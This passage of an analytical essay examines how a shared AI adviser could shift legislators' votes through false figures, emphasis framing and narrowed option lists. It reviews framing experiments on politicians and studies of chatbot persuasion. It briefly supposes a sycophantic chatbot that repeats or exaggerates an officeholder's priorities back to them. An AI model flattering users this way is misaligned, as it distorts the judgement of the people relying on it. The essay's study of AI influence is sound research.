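Weights can also converge without changing any votes. A balanced answer might give jobs, prices and land a third of the weight each. The bill's effects add up to zero, so this frame gives the bill a score of zero. An officeholder who moves towards the frame gets a score closer to zero but never crosses it. Even at a λ of 0.9, when 90% of the differences in weights have gone, A still supports the bill and B and C still oppose it. A frame turns opponents into supporters only if its own weights would favour the bill. So counting how many officeholders changed sides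 doesn't show how far their weights have converged.

Even if one answer has a smaller effect than a λ of 0.3, the effects could add up, because some officeholders consult chatbots every day. If each consultation moved B and C by 5% of the remaining distance, C would change sides at the fifth consultation and B at the sixth. This assumes that every answer leans the same way and that the effect doesn't wear off between consultations, and either assumption could easily be wrong.

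The formula also assumes that everyone has the same λ, but an officeholder who has worked on an issue for years probably moves less than one who is new to it. If C's λ is 0.1 and B's is 0.3, B ends up in favour and C stays opposed at −0.37. If a sycophantic chatbot guesses C's priorities and repeats them back, the frame's weights are C's own and C doesn't move. If it exaggerates them, C moves further away from A.

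Experiments are needed to find out whether λ is above zero for real officeholders. *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (Druckman 2001) describes studies in which an emphasis frame led members of the public to rethink how much each consideration mattered, but politicians have more practice at resisting other people's emphasis.

### Changing the options

So far, A, B and C have chosen between one bill and no bill. Suppose two other versions are possible. In one, the developer pays to connect the data centre to the grid and makes the data centre smaller to afford it. In the other, the developer builds on disused industrial land, where there is less room but no farmland would be lost.

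| Version | Jobs | Prices | Land | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original bill | +5 | −3 | −2 | +2.0 | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Developer pays grid costs | +3 | 0 | −2 | +1.4 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| Disused industrial land | +3 | −2 | 0 | +1.4 | −0.6 | +0.2 |

A now prefers the original bill, B the version in which the developer pays the grid costs, and C the version on industrial land. If the adviser mentions neither alternative, B and C both vote against the original, for different reasons. A colleague might take them for allies, but B would accept the loss of farmland and C would accept higher prices.

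The adviser's omissions could also decide which law passes. A majority of the three would reject the original, but A and B would pass the version with the grid costs, and A and C would pass the one on industrial land. So if all three hear of only one alternative, that one will pass. Under the grid version, C loses the farmland, and under the industrial-land version, B's voters pay more for electricity. This can happen even if the adviser gets every fact right and emphasises nothing in particular.

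An adviser could even overlook a bill that all three would accept. If a bill combined the two changes, with each still lowering the jobs effect by two points, its effects would be +1 on jobs and zero on prices and land. It would score +0.6 for A and +0.2 each for B and C. A would still like the original much better, but the original can't pass. If each of the three could block the bill alone, the combined version would be the only one with a chance.

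The list of options can also leave out rejecting the bill. An officeholder who asks "What is the best way to approve this data centre?" will probably get a list of ways to approve it. If the list contains only the original and the grid version, C picks the grid version (−0.6), although C would rather have no data centre.

Legislatures give someone the power to choose which options members vote on. In May 2001, Senator James Jeffords left the Republican Party and began to caucus with the Democrats, which gave them control of the US Senate. The Democratic leader, Tom Daschle, took over the agenda, and every committee got a new chair. The other 99 senators presumably cared about the same things as before, but different bills could now reach a vote.

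A chatbot has no such formal power, and an officeholder can always add an option that it left out. Its influence over which options are considered depends on the officeholder not thinking of others, or not having time to. B and C might each have supplied options the other missed if they had started from different lists.

### Why a vote doesn't reveal its cause

Suppose B, who used to oppose the data centre, votes for it. B's score was +0.20 if B believed the false jobs figure, and +0.21 if B had the right figure but moved 30% of the way towards the frame. Even a perfect measure of how strongly B supports the bill could hardly distinguish these two explanations.

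A score contains only products of a weight and a believed effect, so expecting twice as many jobs changes the score by the same amount as caring twice as much about each job. Anyone who wants to work out B's weights from B's vote therefore has to assume something about B's beliefs.

Suppose a researcher assumes that B knows the true jobs figure, +5, and that B's weight on land is still 0.2. To explain B's support, the researcher must conclude that B's weight on jobs has risen from 0.2 to more than 0.35, and that B cares less about prices. If B in fact believed the false figure, the researcher has inferred a change in preferences that did not happen.

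Economists have the same problem with ordinary choices. Manski's *Measuring Expectations* (2004) illustrates it with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and another accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters had taken this as evidence that people care about fairness. Manski worked out how much of $100 six types of proposer would offer. Three want as much money as they can get, and three also care about the other player's payoff. Within each group, the three differ in how likely they think the other player is to accept a low offer. The selfish ones offer $25, $50 and $50, and the fair ones offer $50, $50 and $67. Four of the six offer half, but two of those four are selfish and do so only because they fear that the other player would reject anything less.

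An even split in that game is like a vote for the data centre, because officeholders with different weights can make the same choice if their beliefs also differ. Manski's second example is closer to the researcher's mistake about B. Suppose young people ignore their own ability when they estimate how much more they would earn with a degree. A researcher who assumes they take ability into account may wrongly conclude from their choices that they don't care about the money.

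Researchers can make a similar mistake when they are wrong about which options a person had. Economists have traditionally assumed that they know the options, but often they don't. Suppose C picks the grid version from a list that didn't include the industrial site. A researcher who thinks C saw both will conclude that C cares more about prices than about land, when C actually gives land three times as much weight.

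### Correcting the figure

The simplest test, as in the first section, is to see how B responds to news. If only the false jobs figure had won B over, correcting it returns B's score to −1.2. But the false figure and the frame may both have influenced B. With a jobs figure of +12 and a λ of 0.3, B's score is +2.87, and correcting the figure lowers it to +0.21. B still supports the bill, but much less strongly, so it helps to measure the strength of B's support as well as B's vote.

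However, B may keep supporting the bill after the correction even if B's weights haven't changed. B may not believe the correction, especially if it comes from an opponent of the bill. Or B may have promised the developer or a party leader a yes vote and be unwilling to break the promise. The test therefore works better if someone also asks B what the bill will do.

Manski recommends asking for beliefs as probabilities. B might estimate the percent chance that the data centre will employ more than 200 people five years from now, before hearing the adviser, after hearing it, and again after the correction. These estimates would be easier to compare than answers about whether the project will create "many" jobs, because "many" doesn't mean the same thing to everyone. Economists have asked the public such questions since the early 1990s, about, for example, the risk of losing a job and next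 year's income. Manski suggests letting people give a range of probabilities when they aren't sure of a single one, which would suit a legislator with an hour to spend on the whole bill.

If B's estimate becomes accurate again and B still supports the bill without having promised anyone a vote, the most likely explanation is that B's weights have changed.

### Choosing among hypothetical bills

A researcher can also measure weights more directly by making up bills and stating their effects. Each officeholder sees pairs of bills that differ in their effects on jobs, prices and land, and says which one they would rather pass. Because the researcher states the effects and supplies the options, differences in belief should no longer matter, and the researcher knows which options each person had. After enough pairs, the researcher can work out how much of one thing each person will give up for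 another.

Before hearing the adviser, B puts a weight of 0.6 on prices and 0.2 on jobs, so B needs three points on jobs to make up for one lost on prices. After moving 30% towards the frame, B needs only about 1.2. If a bill loses three points on prices and doesn't affect farmland, the old B would accept it only if it gained more than nine points on jobs, while the new B would accept it from about 3.6. A gain of six points on jobs is enough to tell them apart, because the old B would vote no and the new B would vote yes. If the adviser had only given B a false figure for the data centre, B would still vote no.

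A researcher could test whether the adviser caused a change by randomly assigning half of a group of officeholders to use it for some months. Both halves would choose among the hypothetical bills before and after that period. Without the comparison group, an election or a factory closure could explain any change just as well.

The method has some weaknesses with politicians. They are few and busy, and they may give the answers they want their voters to see. They may also doubt the stated effects. A legislator who thinks that developers always exaggerate will discount a promise of 300 jobs, and the researcher will mistake that distrust for a lack of interest in jobs.

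The layout of the questions can also hide an effect of the advice. A table that gives jobs, prices and land a column each frames the choice fairly evenly. If the adviser had only made C think more about jobs, the table might remind C of farmland, and the researcher would find no change in C's weights. That would be the right answer to whether C now cares about different things, but it could miss the advice's effect on C's vote if C has to decide on the real bill that same afternoon with only the adviser's answer to hand. To help separate a lasting change from a passing one, the researcher could ask the questions straight after the advice, again a month later, and once with the adviser's own text in place of the table.

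Hypothetical bills give every officeholder the same options, so the adviser's effect on those options needs a separate test. C could list the versions of the data centre that seem worth considering, first without the adviser and then with it. If the industrial site is on the first list but not the second, the adviser narrowed C's options. If C never thought of the site, someone other than the adviser should suggest it, and C's reaction would show how much its absence had mattered.

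### Comparing votes before and after adoption

Experiments of this kind need officeholders' cooperation. Votes are public, so a researcher could instead use the fact that offices and legislatures start to use AI advisers at different times. Suppose that ten state legislatures buy the same system in one year and ten others buy it two years later. The researcher can compare how voting changed in the two groups during those two years. A recession or a presidential election should affect both groups, so a change that appears only in the first ten, and then in the others once they adopt the system, probably has something to do with the system. A similar comparison is possible within one legislature, where researchers have already found that members who shared staff voted more alike.

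Comparing votes before and after a legislature adopts AI is harder than it would have been for an older technology, because many legislators and staff were using free chatbots before their legislature bought or approved anything. The "before" period therefore already contains some AI advice. Legislatures that adopt early may also differ from the rest in ways that affect their votes, such as having fewer staff and more bills to get through.

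Even a perfect comparison would show only that the adviser changed officeholders' positions. To learn whether it changed their weights, a researcher could look at votes on bills about which nobody consulted it. A false jobs figure for one data centre should not affect B's vote on a mine or a factory subsidy, but if B now cares more about jobs, B should be more willing to support those as well. This pattern isn't conclusive, because B may have picked up a general belief, such as that big projects always create more jobs than people expect, which would affect the same votes. It would still rule out a false belief about one project as the whole explanation, and researchers could ask B about the general belief.

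### The limits of roll-call scaling

Researchers who study voting records rarely work with the raw votes. They use scaling methods, which place each legislator on a line, usually from left to right, according to who votes with whom. These scores can fail to show that legislators with a shared adviser have moved closer together, even though they are a natural place to look for that effect.

Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004), in *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*, explain how one such method works. Every legislator has an ideal point x, and

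probability of voting yes = Φ(βx − α)

Here β describes how sharply the bill divides legislators at one end of the line from those at the other, and α describes how hard the bill is to support. The function Φ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The researcher observes only the votes and must estimate everything else. For a Senate with 100 members and 534 votes, there are 1,168 unknowns, one for each senator and two for each vote.

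The method describes voting well, correctly classifying 89.9% of individual votes in the US House of 1999 and 2000. But the line has no natural zero or unit. Moving every legislator and every bill the same distance to the right leaves the distances between them unchanged, and therefore the votes. Clinton and colleagues compare this with temperature, which is just a number until people agree whether to measure it in Fahrenheit or centigrade. Researchers fix the scale by convention. For example, they may place two well-known senators at −1 and +1, or set the average of all the ideal points to 0 and their standard deviation, a measure of spread, to 1.

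This convention can hide the effect of a frame. Suppose a shared adviser moves every legislator a fraction λ of the way towards a point f, so that x becomes (1 − λ)x + λf. Then

β[(1 − λ)x + λf] − α = β(1 − λ)x − (α − βλf)

The right-hand side is also what the formula would give if the legislators had never moved and the bills had a smaller β and a different α, so the votes are the same in both cases. A researcher who estimates ideal points separately before and after, scaling them each time to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, will find that nobody has moved. The bills will just seem less divisive, and easier or harder to pass.

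The same thing happens on a small scale in the data centre example. The three scores are +2.0, −1.2 and −0.8 before the frame, and +2.45, +0.21 and +0.49 after it. When each set is rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, both become +1.40, −0.84 and −0.56, even though the vote has changed from two to one against the bill to unanimous support.

The unanimous vote would then drop out of the data. If everyone votes yes, the vote doesn't show who is to the left of whom, so Clinton and colleagues exclude unanimous votes, which left them with 1,073 for that House. An older method, W-NOMINATE, also excludes lopsided votes and used only 871. If a shared adviser produced more unanimous votes, the scores would rest on the remaining disagreements, and the legislature could look as divided as before. Counting unanimous and lopsided votes before and after adoption would help, although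 the count also depends on which bills leaders bring to a vote.

Comparing scores over time requires further assumptions. DW-NOMINATE, the best-known set of scores for Congress, assumes that a legislator's position either stays fixed or moves in a straight line. *Substance and Change in Congressional Ideology* argues that such assumptions poorly fit changes that are rapid or later reverse, and finds that a more flexible model works better for Southern Democrats during the New Deal. If legislators changed suddenly in the year they began to use a chatbot, a straight line would spread the change over their whole careers.

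The bills before Congress also change over time. Some common measures don't account for this, so they imply, implausibly, that today's Democrats would have opposed federal laws to protect Black Americans' civil rights after Reconstruction.

The scores that researchers compute for judges have similar limits. Ho and Quinn (2010), in *How Not to Lie with Judicial Votes*, defend such scores as summaries of how judges differ, but warn against comparing them carelessly across periods or treating them as quantities. The scores therefore can't show that, say, 70% of the difference between two judges remains.

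Scores can also show legislators as far apart when their weights have converged. A post on polarisation by the R Street Institute, a think tank, quotes the political scientist Frances Lee, who argues that these methods can't distinguish partisan conflict from ideological conflict. Members of two parties might come to want the same things but still vote against each other to win the next election, and the scores would show a wide gap.

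Identical bills give a fixed point of comparison, which solves part of the problem. *Anchors Away* (Asmussen and Jo, 2016) matches votes and cosponsorship decisions on identical bills that came up in different sessions or in both chambers of Congress, so it doesn't have to assume anything about how far legislators moved between 1991 and 2011. If the same data-centre bill failed in one session and passed unanimously in a later one, the match would reveal a shift that everyone had made together. Comparing branches would also help with the question of checks. *Bridge Ideal Points* (Bailey, 2021) puts presidents, members of Congress and Supreme Court justices on one scale for 1950 to 2020, partly by using 42,415 positions that members of Congress took on Supreme Court cases, for instance in legal briefs or tweets.

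An identical bill is the same policy, *p* in Gilligan and Krehbiel's terms, but legislators may expect different results from it each time. B might vote against the data centre in one session and for it in the next because B now puts more weight on jobs or because B believed a false forecast. The matched votes would give the same estimate of B's new position in either case. Researchers could tell the two causes apart only if someone had asked B in both sessions how many jobs the data centre would bring.

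## Whether framing changes what politicians prefer

An officeholder may start to support the data centre because of a false jobs figure or because the adviser's answer emphasised jobs. The size of the second effect depends on λ, the fraction of the distance that officeholders move towards a frame. Nobody seems to have measured λ for politicians advised by a chatbot. The closest evidence comes from four decades of framing experiments, a few of which included sitting politicians.

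### Two kinds of frame

An equivalency frame states the same facts in different but logically equivalent words. The best-known example is in Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked people to imagine that a disease would kill 600 Americans unless the government acted, and to choose between two programmes. Some people read that the first programme would save 200, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Others read that 400 would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

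The two descriptions are equivalent, because saving 200 out of 600 people means that 400 die. The gamble also saves 200 people on average. But 72% chose the certain programme when the description gave the number saved, and only 22% did when it gave the number who would die.

Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point, and each additional life matters a little less than the one before. Suppose, as an illustration, that the size of a gain or loss in people's minds is the square root of the number of lives. In the "saved" wording, the certain programme is then worth √200, or about 14.1, and the gamble is worth a third of √600, or about 8.2. In the "die" wording, the certain programme is worth −√400, or −20, and the gamble is worth two-thirds of −√600, or about −16.3. So the certain programme looks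 better in the first wording and the gamble looks better in the second.

The weights formula from the previous section can't produce this reversal. Both wordings have the same expected effects, so a person with the same weights should give the same answer to each. The wordings differ in the point from which the person counts gains and losses. The disease problem therefore shows that wording can change a position, but it doesn't give a value for λ.

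An emphasis frame stresses one consideration over others. For example, one answer about the data centre might dwell on jobs and another on farmland. The two answers aren't logically equivalent, because a reader could learn different things from each. A chatbot's summary of a bill is closer to an emphasis frame than to an equivalency frame. But most of the experiments on politicians used equivalency frames, which are easier to build and score.

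### Members of parliament and the disease problem

In *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2017), Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues gave the disease problem to members of parliament and citizens in Belgium, Canada and Israel. Each person read only one of the two wordings. The supporting materials give results for 154 politicians and 1,557 citizens.

| Share choosing the gamble | "Saved" wording | "Die" wording |
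|---|---|---|
| Members of parliament | 41% | 80% |
| Citizens | 36% | 71% |

The wording shifted the politicians' choices by 39 percentage points and the citizens' by 35. In both versions, the politicians were somewhat more likely than the citizens to choose the gamble. The shift among Israeli politicians was only 16 points, but just 29 of them took part, too few to tell whether they differ from the other politicians. The Belgian politicians in this experiment all came from Flanders.

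A framing effect like this can make officeholders agree more often without changing what any of them cares about. Suppose three politicians face the disease problem, and a separate coin toss decides which of the two wordings each one gets. Based on the figures in the table, all three would choose the same programme about 28% of the time. If one adviser instead tossed a coin once and gave all three the same wording, they would do so about 40% of the time.

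Sheffer and colleagues also found that politicians were more likely than citizens to stick with an option when the question presented it as the status quo. An adviser that labels one version of the data-centre bill "current policy" may therefore make A, B and C all more likely to favour it.

Studies of other politicians mostly find the same effects, but their estimates of the size differ. In *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?*, Linde and Vis (2017) gave Dutch members of parliament standard choices with real rewards and invented political dilemmas. They compared the answers with expected utility theory, in which a rational person weighs each outcome by its probability and ignores the wording. The politicians departed from the theory as prospect theory predicts, but somewhat less than other people do. An earlier experiment, *How politicians make decisions under risk*, likewise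 found that politicians broke the rules of expected utility but seemed more rational than students. *In a league of their own*, which compares Dutch local politicians with students, finds little difference between the two groups.

Linde and Vis also asked whether politicians judge gains and losses by policy or by votes when a decision affects both. Votes appeared to matter more. If that is right, an adviser who tells B that the bill "could lose you support in the suburbs" may change B's willingness to take risks more than one who describes the bill's effect on electricity prices.

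### Reminding politicians of their voters

In the information-only view, officeholders keep their own aims because they answer to different voters. In *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*, Sheffer and Loewen (2019) tested what happens when politicians are thinking about those voters. They gave 440 serving local politicians across the United States a modified disease problem, worded in terms of either gains or losses. They also primed some of the politicians with a reminder that the decision was public and could affect the next election.

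The gain and loss wording changed the American politicians' choices, as it had those of the members of parliament. The reminder made politicians more willing to gamble only if they intended to run again. So voters' influence does seem to depend on a politician's ambition to stay in office, which fits the information-only view. But an adviser could easily add such a reminder. If the answer about the data centre ended with a sentence on how local voters might react, A, B and C might all become a little more willing to gamble, even though their voters want different things.

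The result may not hold elsewhere. Sheffer and colleagues tried a similar reminder on members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel, and 54% of those who got the strong version chose the gamble, against 60% of the others. That difference is in the opposite direction and could easily be due to chance. They also asked members of parliament about a small-business loan programme that had returned less than the government put in. Officials wanted another $100 million to recover the rest. When the scenario included an election a month away and reporters asking the politicians to declare how they would vote, 81% supported the extra money, against 86% without the election, which could also be due to chance. The American study deserves more weight because it had almost three times as many politicians as the disease experiment in the three parliaments. But the results may also differ because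 local officials and members of parliament hold different jobs, and we can't tell from these two studies which explanation is right.

### Economic frames and expertise

Responding to a disease that kills 600 people is very different from deciding industrial policy. In *Choice in politics*, Kuehnhanss, Heyndels and Hilken (2015) rewrote the disease problem as three economic decisions and gave them to 127 students and professionals. In the first, a government must choose how to lend six billion euros to a European Union member state in trouble. The second is about imports of materials that industry needs, and the third is about jobs in an industry that the government is opening up to competition. Each decision offers a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble, described either by what the country keeps or by what it loses.

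The table gives the share of people who chose the certain option. The "more qualified" had at least five years of university study and some work experience.

| Decision | Wording | Everyone | More qualified | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | Gains | 75% | 77% | 73% |
| | Losses | 35% | 25% | 45% |
| Imports | Gains | 70% | 77% | 63% |
| | Losses | 51% | 41% | 59% |
| Jobs | Gains | 78% | 70% | 85% |
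| | Losses | 52% | 59% | 46% |

Wording affected all three decisions, the loan most. It affected the better-qualified group more than the others on the loan and imports but less on jobs, so better qualifications did not consistently reduce the effect. With only 59 people in the better-qualified group, the estimated differences between the two groups are very rough.

Kuehnhanss and colleagues defined expertise by the criteria governments use to recruit officials, and they apply their results to politics with some confidence. But only about 6% of the sample were public officials, and the median professional had three years of work experience, so the study is better evidence about the people who draft briefings than about the politicians who vote on them.

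The survey also included an older question that asks people to trade off inflation against jobs. One version described the job outcomes as 90% and 95% employment, and the other as 10% and 5% unemployment. Quattrone and Tversky reported in 1988 that this change of wording affected people's choices, but it made no significant difference in this sample.

### Whether politicians differ from the public

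If politicians respond to frames as ordinary citizens do, researchers can draw on the far larger number of experiments on citizens. Joshua Kertzer tested this in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022). He collected experiments run on both the public and elites, such as current or former politicians, civil servants and military officers. Of 162 comparisons between the two groups, 39 showed a difference that chance would not easily explain. After he corrected for the number of comparisons, 19 remained, about 12% of the total.

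Guntermann and Lenz (2022) checked the finding in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*. They removed 23 comparisons that weren't real tests of a political decision and combined near-duplicates, but that raised the share with a clear difference only to 23%. More seriously, only 28 of the treatments had clearly moved the public and only 30 the elites. A treatment that moves nobody can't show that one group is easier to move than the other.

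Of the 30 treatments that moved elites, 19 (63%) moved them by a different amount than the public. That share probably exaggerates the gap, because selecting experiments in which elites moved a lot also selects some in which they did so by chance. Even so, it is a reason not to substitute a survey of citizens for a survey of legislators.

The warning against using the public as a guide to politicians applies least to the disease problem, which tests a well-known psychological bias. When Guntermann and Lenz left out experiments on such biases, the share of clear differences between politicians and the public rose from 23% to 30%, so the two groups are more alike on those biases than in the other experiments. The direct comparison in Belgium, Canada and Israel is consistent with this. But the public may be a poor guide to how politicians respond to emphasis frames on a bill they have worked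 on for years.

Kertzer similarly found that elites and the public hold different opinions on foreign policy mostly because elites have different demographic characteristics, such as more education, and much less because of what they know. Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020) concluded more bluntly that elites argue from class and demographic bias instead of expertise. Even Kertzer's milder finding gives little reason to assume that expertise makes politicians resistant to framing.

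### How emphasis frames work

In *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance* (1997), Thomas Nelson, Rosalee Clawson and Zoe Oxley showed students one of two television reports on a Ku Klux Klan rally in Ohio. One report was mainly about the Klan's right to speak, and the other about the danger of disorder. Students who watched the first were more willing to let the Klan hold its events.

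A second experiment tested why. Students read one of two versions of a news story about a Klan rally on their campus, and rated how important ideas such as free speech and public safety were in deciding whether to allow it. Researchers also measured how quickly words connected with those ideas came to mind. The version students read affected how important they considered each idea, but not how quickly they thought of it. This fits the belief-importance account, in which a frame changes how much weight people give to considerations they already have. If that account is right, λ is above zero, at least while people are thinking about the question.

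However, the students rated importance for only one decision. They may have cared about free speech in general as much as before and concluded only that it mattered more in this case. Similarly, C could read an answer about jobs, decide that this bill is mostly about jobs, and still care about farmland in every other vote. A change in C's preferences in the strict sense would show up in those other votes too.

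Other researchers think that emphasis frames also change beliefs. A report about the danger of disorder gives viewers a reason to expect violence, and someone who expects more violence can oppose a rally without caring more about safety. In *More Than Weighting Cognitive Importance* (2008), Rune Slothuus gave Danish students one of two newspaper articles on a welfare reform. The articles influenced opinion by changing both how important students found different considerations and what they believed the reform would do. *News Framing and Public Opinion* (2012), by Sophie Lecheler and Claes de Vreese, also found both effects, with the change in beliefs more prominent. In a working paper, *Can Citizens Be Framed?*, Thomas Leeper and Slothuus argue that much of what researchers treat as emphasis is new information.

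This dispute matters for the two views of shared advisers because a correct jobs figure can undo a change in C's beliefs but not a change in the weight C gives to each consideration. One way to find out which one changed would be to give C every relevant figure before the slanted answer, but in most framing experiments people get the figures and the slant together.

The belief-importance account also predicts that framing affects well-informed people more than others, because people can give more weight to a consideration only if they already have it in mind. Nelson, Oxley and Clawson made this prediction, and their experiment in *Toward a Psychology of Framing Effects* (1997) supported it. New information, by contrast, has the most effect on people who knew little. A legislator who has sat through three hearings on data centres may therefore learn little from new information but still be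 fairly easily swayed by how the issue is framed.

Experts' values may also determine how a frame affects them. *Finding the Right Value* describes an experiment on professional farmers and no-till agriculture, which means planting without ploughing. How a frame affected farmers' interest in the method depended on how much they valued the environment, especially when the frame was new to them. The study's hypothesis was that a frame that clashes with experts' values can even push them the other way. Where that happens, one slanted answer would persuade A but push C the other way, widening the gap between their positions. In the formula with a single λ, the gap shrinks.

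People also consider who is speaking. James Druckman's *On the Limits of Framing Effects* (2001) attributed the same argument about help for the poor either to Colin Powell, then a widely respected former general, or to Jerry Springer, the host of a rowdy talk show. The argument swayed people only when it was attributed to Powell. Officeholders differ in how much they trust chatbots. Senator King trusts Claude for data but is wary of its analysis, so an emphasis frame from Claude may influence him less than it influences Wildberger, who uses it to organise his thoughts.

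Framing can also affect which problems politicians consider, before they weigh the options. Stefaan Walgrave, Julie Sevenans and colleagues (2018) found in *What Draws Politicians' Attention?* that the way a message presents a problem affects whether politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel pay attention to it. A politician who ignores a message about farmland cares about land as much as before but won't apply that concern to the problem.

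### Rival frames

In most of these experiments, people read one frame and answered at once. In politics, opponents usually answer back. Druckman studied what happens when they do in *Political Preference Formation* (2004), using several problems like the one about the disease. Some participants read one wording, and some read it together with the opposite wording. Others discussed the problem before answering, in small groups whose members had read either the same wording or different ones.

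The framing effect appeared among people who had seen only one wording. It was much weaker, and often vanished, among people who had read both wordings or had talked to people who had read the other one. Discussion among people who had read the same wording reduced the effect less. The wording makes little difference once somebody points out that saving 200 of 600 people means 400 die.

Emphasis frames are harder to cancel because they stress different considerations, such as free speech and public safety, rather than describing the same one in different words. Dennis Chong and Druckman studied them in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), with experiments on a plan to limit urban growth and on a rally by an extremist group. They first tested which arguments people considered strong and which weak. When people heard strong arguments on both sides, the effects roughly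 cancelled out, and people fell back on their original values. A strong argument had more influence than a weak one, even when people heard the weak one more often. A weak argument could even push people further towards the strong argument on the other side.

An officeholder who hears a strong case from both sides is fairly safe from framing. A shared adviser can supply both cases, and for equivalency frames this works as well as having a rival, because B can verify that the two wordings are equivalent. B can ask the chatbot to restate a forecast in terms of losses, check that the numbers match, and see whether the answer still feels right. B has to think to ask for the second wording, though.

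With emphasis frames, the adviser also determines how strong the competing frame is. An answer on the data centre might give three detailed paragraphs on jobs and then add that "some residents may have concerns about land use". This looks balanced but pairs a strong argument with a weak one, and might leave C more favourable to the bill than reading about jobs alone would. A farmers' union would have made a stronger case for farmland. Asking a chatbot for the best argument against the bill should help, but the chatbot still determines which argument that is, and A, B and C will tend to get the same one.

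Discussion is also a weaker protection if everyone has used the same adviser. When A, B and C meet in committee after reading the same answer, they resemble Druckman's groups in which everyone had the same wording. In a legislature with several sources of advice, somebody has usually read a different version. Sycophancy might accidentally give A and C different frames, and discussion could then work as it did in the mixed groups. That would help only if they compare what they read before either becomes attached to it.

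### How long the effect lasts

In *Framing and Deliberation* (2003), Druckman and Kjersten Nelson gave people articles about campaign finance reform that stressed either free speech or the influence of special interests. The articles changed opinions immediately, but the effect had gone ten days later. Lecheler and de Vreese found more durable effects in *Getting Real* (2011). They questioned people again after a day, a week or two weeks, and some of the change remained after two weeks, most of all among people with moderate political knowledge.

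Timing also affects what happens when frames compete. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman found that opposing messages cancelled out when people received them at the same time. When days or weeks separated the messages, most people gave more weight to the latest, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. The first message's effect lasted longer among people who had thought carefully about it.

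That gives an advantage to whichever adviser an officeholder consults last. A, B and C would usually each hear last from a different source, perhaps a lobbyist, a party meeting or an angry constituent. If all three check the same chatbot on their way into the chamber, they also share their last adviser.

A frame that changes one answer in a survey is poor evidence of a change in lasting preferences. The disease problem is the clearest case. The politicians in Sheffer and colleagues' study answered it once, right after reading one wording, and nothing suggests that they valued lives differently afterwards. Kuehnhanss and colleagues cite a study by Deborah Frisch in which the framing effect appeared even in people who agreed, on reflection, that the two versions deserved the same answer. If people reject a preference once they see both versions, it is hard to count it as a new preference. Nelson,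 Clawson and Oxley's results are better evidence that framing changes preferences, because importance ratings at least measure how much weight people give to different considerations. But the results cover one decision by students, and some of the change may have come from new beliefs.

A framing effect on survey answers that fades in ten days can still matter if a vote takes place before then, because the law remains in force after legislators return to their usual priorities. A shared frame on the day of the vote could therefore get a bill past B and C, and so weaken a check, without lastingly changing what they care about.

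Regular use could also keep a fading effect alive. The previous section supposed that each consultation moves an officeholder 5% of the remaining distance to the frame, and that nothing wears off. Suppose instead that an officeholder asks the chatbot about the data centre every day and that a fixed share of the accumulated effect wears off before the next day. The effect then settles at

λ = 0.05 / (1 − 0.95 × (1 − share that wears off))

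If half the effect wears off each day, λ settles at about 0.10, and neither B nor C changes sides. If a fifth wears off, λ settles at about 0.21, and only C changes sides. If a tenth wears off, λ settles at about 0.34, and both support the bill. We can't tell which of these rates is realistic, because most experiments gave only one or two doses, and to members of the public. In the middle case, C would have to keep asking to stay in favour, because after two weeks without asking, λ would drop to about 0.01 and C would oppose the data centre again.

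## What AI advice changes in the people who use it

In a framing experiment, people read a short text that a researcher wrote beforehand. A chatbot can answer their questions and objections, and it can write several hundred words in seconds. It might therefore change minds more than a newspaper article does, or it might change different things. The experiments described here all recruited members of the public, and most measured only whether people supported or opposed a policy. It therefore takes some care to infer whether the AI changed what people believed or what they cared about, and more care to apply the answer to officeholders.

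### Persuading people with facts

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 AI models instructed to argue for one side. Participants rated their agreement with that side from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which took nine minutes on average. Under the average set of conditions, agreement afterward was 9.4 points higher than in a control group without such a conversation.

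The researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight persuasion strategies. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model chose how to persuade. Moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's values, did worse than letting the model choose. Giving the model information about the listener added less than half a point.

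Hackenburg and colleagues counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between the conditions they tested, and 75% among models that companies had trained for public release.

This fits the information-only view, because people seem to respond more to claims about the world than to appeals to their values. But Hackenburg and colleagues measured agreement with a policy, not what people expected the policy to do or how much they cared about each result. If a chatbot makes 25 claims about a data centre and 20 of them concern jobs, C learns a lot about jobs and also spends nine minutes thinking mostly about them. The number of claims could affect C's agreement by changing C's beliefs, C's weights, or both.

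In June 2026, some of the same researchers compared AI with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). They recruited ordinary members of the public, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 championship debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. All the conversations were in writing. The table gives the shift in agreement compared with a non-political chat.

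| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Championship debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and looked at what it would have written in their place. They made more factual claims afterwards, but the improvement in their results could easily be due to chance.

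The AI normally wrote replies of 294 words in under a second, while the coached debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims in a conversation instead of 37, and it went from being more persuasive than the debaters to exactly as persuasive. An office could therefore make its chatbot less persuasive by requiring short answers, but its staff would also learn less from each one.

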